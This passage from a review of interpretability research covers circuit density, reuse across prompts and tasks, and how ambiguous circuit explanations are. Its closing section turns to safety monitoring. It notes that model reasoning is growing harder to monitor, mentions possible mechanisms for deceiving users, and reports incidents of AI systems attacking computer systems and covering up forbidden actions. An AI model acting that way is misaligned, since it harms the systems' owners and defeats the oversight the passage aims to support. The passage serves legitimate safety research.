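| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the connections are unnecessary, but a very large number are still needed. The predictions became much worse when only 1 percent of the connections were kept, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

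In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, 12.7 percent had no effect, and the remaining 40 percent or so were harmful. A weight with almost no real effect will look helpful or harmful by chance, so measurement noise alone would make about 44 percent look helpful. The 47.6 percent figure therefore does not show that nearly half the weights are useful. When Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful, which is better evidence that many weights are useful.

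Some helpful weights matter far more than others. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4 percent of all virtual weights provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and about 13.6 percent provide 99 percent. Scaling up from the sample suggests that the helpful weights in the whole model lower the loss by about 6 nats. If the effects of removing weights simply added up, losing 10 percent of this reduction would raise the loss by 0.6 nats and cut the probability of the right token by nearly half. Losing 1 percent would raise the loss by 0.06 nats, which is close to the measured increase when only the most effective 15 percent of weights are kept. A reasonably accurate account of this model thus seems to need about 45 million connections rather than 8 million.

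The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample was about 8 percent of the total benefit from the helpful ones. This is a rare direct estimate of how much interference harms a trained language model, and it suggests that the harm is modest. The estimate may not apply to other models, because this one is tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have corrected some of the harmful weights or added more interfering circuits.

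Weak helpful connections may be the bigger problem for circuit analysis, because a diagram that leaves out every connection below some threshold can omit many that matter only in combination. Researchers can check for this by removing all the omitted connections from the model at once and measuring the loss, then removing random subsets in case some effects cancel.

### What a better basis would have to do

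Turner and colleagues call the model "still dense in this basis", meaning that it has too many useful connections when its units are tokens, positions, latents and scores. They doubt that a better ranking of the weights would help much, because so many are useful. The same computation might need far fewer connections if the model were divided into different units.

Suppose 1,000 tokens end a word, 1,000 others begin one, and the model has learned that a new word usually starts when the last one ends. With only tokens as units, this rule takes a million connections, all of them helpful. Adding a unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 2,000, half leading into the unit and half leading out. Turner and colleagues suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might simplify the model in a similar way. In a better basis, nearly all the weights would be ineffective or harmful,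 and the few helpful ones would be easy to study.

Some of the density may result from poorly chosen units. Several of the transcoder's latents are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. But badly chosen latents cannot explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", because it connects two tokens rather than latents.

### Unused connections in a larger model

Anthropic's researchers found that their transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had many virtual weights between latents that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested at the time that these were interference weights, but had no further evidence.

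To reduce the influence of such weights, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how active its source is when its target is active. The result is called expected residual attribution. A weight of 5 between latents that are never active together counts as 0, and a weight of 0.5 counts as 1 if its source has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active. A second version emphasizes times when the target is strongly active. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gives similar results to expected residual attribution in their small model, which is some evidence that the less compute-intensive measure is reasonable.

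Measuring the weight between two latents by when they are active together can miss suppression. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the weight between them counts as zero even though it has an effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents, so such connections can be important. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem for weights that lead to latents by calculating whether the target would have become active without the weight.

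Interference was the original reason for building attribution graphs one prompt at a time. A false connection does not affect such a graph if its source or its target is inactive on that prompt. But each graph explains only one prompt, and the model may work differently on others.

### Circuits that change from prompt to prompt

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much circuits vary between examples of the same task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they scored every unit with integrated gradients or RelP and took the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They then measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs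 to the task's circuit.

The result depended almost entirely on the choice of unit:

| Unit | Median reuse, integrated gradients | Median reuse, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

High reuse is easy to achieve with large units, because an MLP layer with 8,192 neurons counts as reused even if two prompts depend on completely different neurons inside it. On logic puzzles, the recurring heads and layers were only slightly more important than other heads and layers, so a unit can recur without being important to the task.

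Low reuse among neurons may be partly due to how large the circuits are. Even in the model with the fewest neurons, the top 10 percent is about 23,000 neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject-verb agreement. Many of the 23,000 may have been included by chance. But Li and Subramani also tried the top 1 percent, and reuse was still much lower among neurons than among the larger units.

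Another reason is that a single task can contain many different cases. Arora and colleagues found separate neurons for each last digit of a sum. A neuron that matters only when the answer ends in 7 is useful on about a tenth of addition problems, so it can't appear in half of the circuits. Addition may then have a family of small circuits with a few neurons in common. Across the models and tasks, removing such shared neurons (those in at least half of the examples' circuits) lowered accuracy, relative to the original accuracy, by about 50 percentage points more than removing the same number of other neurons.

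Researchers can check whether a circuit explains more than one prompt by finding it with one set of examples and testing it on others, preferably with different wording. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence carried over to reworded prompts, but with extra connections. The paper warns against assuming either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it will fail there.

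### Damage to other tasks

A circuit can be essential to a task without being specific to it. If every task depends on a certain MLP layer, removing that layer will ruin addition but reveal little about how the model adds. Li and Subramani therefore measured what they call the specificity gap, which is the damage to a task from removing its own circuit minus the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 percentage points and removing the other circuits lowers it by 69 on average, the gap is 1 point.

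The average gap was only 0.7 points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, but 29.4 and 26.8 points for circuits made of neurons. Neuron circuits for different tasks also shared almost no neurons, except those for the easy and hard versions of the same science exam. This is fairly direct evidence that unrelated tasks depend mainly on different neurons, as circuit analysis requires. One exception was a task of completing a sentence with the right name, where removing the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

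Li and Subramani used zero ablation, but repeating the main tests with mean ablation did not change their conclusions. They also ran the tests on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder latents as the units. These circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent between examples, so using latents did not stop circuits from varying between prompts.

Circuits can overlap without interfering. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 14 whole MLP layers and three attention heads in common. One head attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. These shared components seem to do general work that any task can use. A model that reused general components might be easier to understand than one with a separate copy for each task, but a diagram of any one task's circuit would have to mark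 which components were shared.

Overlap between the circuits for two tasks does not by itself show that a model uses the same method for both. Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions. Earlier researchers had sometimes taken shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), the GPT-2 Medium circuits for choosing the right name and choosing an object's color shared 78 percent of their attention heads. The overlap between these two tasks also varies by model. In a preliminary test, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task in two larger models and found that five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

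Researchers can check whether a circuit is specific to a task by removing it and testing the model on both that task and others. They can also remove a random set of units of the same number and type for comparison. These checks matter most to people who want to edit a model, because changing a whole weight matrix to correct one fact may also change other behaviors that use the same matrix.

### Many circuits for the same behavior

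Different methods can yield different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit. With heads and MLP layers as units, circuits found with integrated gradients and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did here.

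When methods disagree in this way, one of them could be wrong, or the network could have several equally good explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of it as a separate network and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

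Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is present, 1 when either is present alone, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and AND if only those above 1.5 do. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if the neurons' activations were consistent with the logic assigned to them at every step. The 85 circuits still had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

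They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out each algorithm's steps. To test a match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, they replaced some of the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. Even experiments that intervene in a network may therefore not identify a single algorithm.

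When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have many more tasks but also many more neurons, so these results do not show whether explanations of their circuits would be more or less ambiguous.

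Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in part of a larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each and contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

The counts probably overstate the ambiguity that a careful researcher would face. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by an unimportant neuron, and a circuit passed the test if it worked with everything else removed. Bushnaq and colleagues showed that circuits can pass this test but fail when other parts of the model are restored, either at random or in the most damaging combination. This stricter test would probably eliminate many of the circuits but might still leave more than one. Choosing the smallest circuit would not resolve the ambiguity either, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation.

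They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe motion in different terms and make the same predictions. An explanation that reliably predicts a model's behavior and helps people change it may be good enough for many purposes, even if others work equally well. It is less satisfactory for deciding whether a model contains a particular mechanism, such as one for deceiving its users, because an equally good explanation might not include that mechanism. In such cases, researchers can repeat the analysis with other methods and random seeds, report only what the results have in common, and look for inputs on which the remaining explanations make different predictions.

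### Why Anthropic's team changed its main aim

These problems make it harder to reverse-engineer a whole network, which was for years the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models think at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

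One reason Lindsey gives is that safety researchers need interpretability now. They want to understand misaligned behavior, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model. They also worry that reading a model's written reasoning will become less reliable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that examine a model's activations directly.

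Lindsey also points to recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context led to the action. These reasons make other work more urgent, but they don't show that full decomposition is impossible. A monitor may need only one reliable signal from a model's activations, and an investigation may need to explain only one decision, so both can be useful without a complete account of the model's circuits.
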